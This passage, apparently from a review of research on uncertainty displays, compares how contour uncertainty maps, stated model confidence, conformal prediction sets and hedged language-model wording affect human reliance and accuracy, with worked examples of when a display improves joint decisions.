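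The later study used a different kind of map from the earlier one. Five experts had already drawn an outline for each patient. The researchers picked one outline at random, presented it as a model's work, and used the differences among the experts as the uncertainty map. The map therefore showed real ambiguity, but it wasn't designed to show a model's mistakes, and the expert's outline probably contained few errors. The result is strong evidence that a map saves little time when the outline is already good, but weaker evidence about outlines with serious errors.

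Maruccio and colleagues also found that the clinicians had little trust in the maps and mainly used them to confirm what they already thought. Workload, mood and memory influenced their decisions more than the maps did. The clinicians saw a possible use for the maps when outlines were poor, if they could come to trust them.

### Confidence beside a prediction

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested whether people use a stated probability to decide when to follow a model. They recruited 72 people online to predict whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight attributes such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases with feedback, each person judged 40 more. They gave their own answer first, then saw information about the model and chose between their answer and the model's. A correct final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2.

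Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". Independently, half saw the model's prediction, while the others decided whether to hand the case to the model without seeing its prediction. The probabilities were well calibrated. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%, so the model's expected accuracy in the experiment was about 75%, lower than its usual 84%.

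People who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was high, even if they couldn't see its prediction. But Zhang, Liao and Bellamy caution that this may not lead to more accurate decisions, because the person may have nothing to add when the model is unsure. In their task, people and the model worked from almost the same information. Half of the participants worked with a model that ignored marital status, and were told that they could see this attribute and the model couldn't. But leaving it out only lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 83%, so knowing it probably helped people little.

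The paper also tested explanations that show how much each attribute contributed to a prediction. These had no noticeable effect on whether people trusted the right predictions, though in theory people might recognize a doubtful case by seeing that no attribute stands out.

A display can also do harm if its probabilities are wrong. Suppose a model's confidence is 90% on each of 100 cases, but it gets only 70 right, while a doctor working alone would get 80 right. If the doctor trusts the number and follows the model every time, ten more patients get a wrong answer. Experiments with a betting game suggest that the damage can last, because even a few wrong answers with inaccurate confidence reduced players' trust and their results, and recovery was very slow.

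### Choosing from a prediction set

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested conformal prediction sets with 450 people on three tasks. One group named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds. Another identified the emotion in Reddit comments, and the third classified highlighted names in sentences from Wikipedia, for example as a company or a politician.

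In each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the top-three lists and the conformal sets so that both contained the correct answer about equally often, and told people how often. The conformal sets were shorter when the model was more confident.

The table gives the benefit of conformal sets in standard deviations of people's accuracy. All of these differences were statistically significant.

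| Task | Accuracy of the model's best guess | Average size of the conformal set | Benefit over no help | Benefit over three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

This is good evidence that conformal sets are more useful than lists of a fixed length. The sets helped most when they contained only one answer. They did not consistently save time, perhaps because reading and comparing several answers takes effort.

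However, people with conformal sets were not always more accurate than the model alone. On emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's best guess, which was right 67.2% of the time. The model alone was also more accurate on names. On photographs, people were more accurate than the model even without help.

For emotions, the sets contained the right answer in about 92% of cases, but people chose it in at most 59%. At least four-fifths of their errors therefore occurred when the right answer was in the set they saw. The display did not show which answer the model rated most likely, or how likely each one was. Cresswell and colleagues deliberately left this information out to isolate the effect of the sets, but it would have helped people choose.

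People also need to know when to choose an answer outside the set. For emotions, they chose from the conformal set 92% of the time, which matches the stated probability that the set contained the right answer. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the size of the sets may help people judge when to trust them. But the matching percentages don't show that people chose outside the set when it lacked the right answer. In 1,000 cases, about 80 sets would lack the right answer, and people would choose outside the set about 80 times. If these choices were unrelated to whether the set contained the right answer, the two would coincide in only about six cases.

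Results varied by object. People and the model together were sometimes more accurate than either alone on objects where the model was better than people, such as backpacks and candles. But when the model was poor at an object, such as bandages or batteries, its sets tended to make people less accurate than they were without help.

The experiment did not compare conformal sets with the more common display, a single prediction and its probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that it remains unclear how sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty, and that there is no single best way to use a set. Suppose a strong treatment is worthwhile only if the probability of pattern 5 is above .30. A tissue patch with a probability of .80 for pattern 4 and .15 for pattern 5 can have the same set, {4, 5}, as a patch with .36 and .61, even though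 only the second patient should have the treatment.

The doctor could use calibrated probabilities to calculate which treatment has the better expected result. A set only lists the possibilities, so the doctor has to add a rule, such as preparing for the worst one or choosing by personal judgment. The best rule depends on what the doctor knows and how harmful each mistake would be.

### Believing a language model

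A language model usually answers in fluent sentences without giving a probability, so readers have to judge from the text how reliable the answer is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice and short-answer questions to compare people's confidence in such answers with the model's confidence. People tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were, especially when the explanations were longer.

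The experiments distinguish two gaps between readers and the model. The calibration gap is the difference between how confident readers are in the model's answers and how confident the model is. For example, if the model gives its answers an average probability of 60% and readers think that 80% of them are right, the gap is 20 percentage points. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well readers and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. If readers' confidence has an AUROC of .60 and the model's probabilities have an AUROC of .75, the probabilities contain useful information about the model's errors that readers aren't getting.

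Changing the style of the explanations to match the model's confidence narrowed both gaps. This is encouraging because it needs no chart or percentage, only wording that sounds less certain when the model is less certain. But the wording can be only as informative as the model's confidence, so a confidently wrong model would sound more convincing when readers most need a warning. Readers who correctly doubt an answer still need another way to find the right one, such as a search or their own knowledge.

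### When a display can improve decisions

For a display to make a person and a model more accurate together than the model alone, the score has to pick out the model's errors, and the person has to do better than the model on the cases it picks out. Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 cases right, and a display leads a doctor to take over the 20 with the lowest scores:

| Situation | Model's right answers in the 20 cases | Doctor's right answers in the 20 cases | Total correct |
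|---|---|---|---|
| The score finds errors, and the doctor has extra information | 10 | 14 | 89 |
| The score finds errors, but the doctor finds the same cases hard | 10 | 8 | 83 |
| The score is random, and the doctor has extra information | 17 | 14 | 82 |

Only the doctor with a useful score and extra information improves on the model's 85. That doctor doesn't have to be better than the model overall, because 14 of 20 is 70%, which is lower than the model's average accuracy but higher than its 50% on these cases.

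The experiments meet these requirements to different degrees:

| Experiment | Does the display point to errors? | What can people add? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy) | Yes, the confidence was well calibrated | Little, since they had almost the same information | People relied more on confident predictions, but a gain in accuracy was not assured |
| Photographs (Cresswell and colleagues) | Probably, since larger sets went with harder cases | Better recognition of some objects | Sets helped, and people were more accurate than the model |
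| Emotions and names (Cresswell and colleagues) | Probably, for the same reason | Less, since the model was more accurate | Sets helped, but the model alone did better |
| Prostate outlines (Rogowski and colleagues) | Not tested | Clinical experience | Faster work, with no measure of accuracy |
| Rectal cancer outlines (Maruccio and colleagues) | No, it showed where experts disagreed | Clinical experience | No saving in time, with no measure of accuracy |

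In all three of Cresswell and colleagues' tasks, people without help also did worse on the cases that produced large sets. Sending people the cases the model finds hardest can therefore leave them with the ones they are also worst at. Doctors may escape this problem if they can order another test or look up the patient's history, because that gives them information the model lacks.

Participants in the online experiments by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy and by Cresswell and colleagues also learned after every case whether they had been right, so they could find out how far to trust the display. Such feedback is rare in hospitals, where an oncologist who accepts a slightly wrong outline may never learn of the error.

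A stronger test of a radiotherapy overlay would use outlines with known errors, including some in areas that the overlay marks as certain. Each clinician would correct some outlines with the overlay and some without, in random order, and never see the same patient twice. The researchers could then count how many errors the clinicians fixed and how many good areas they made worse, as well as measure the time they saved.
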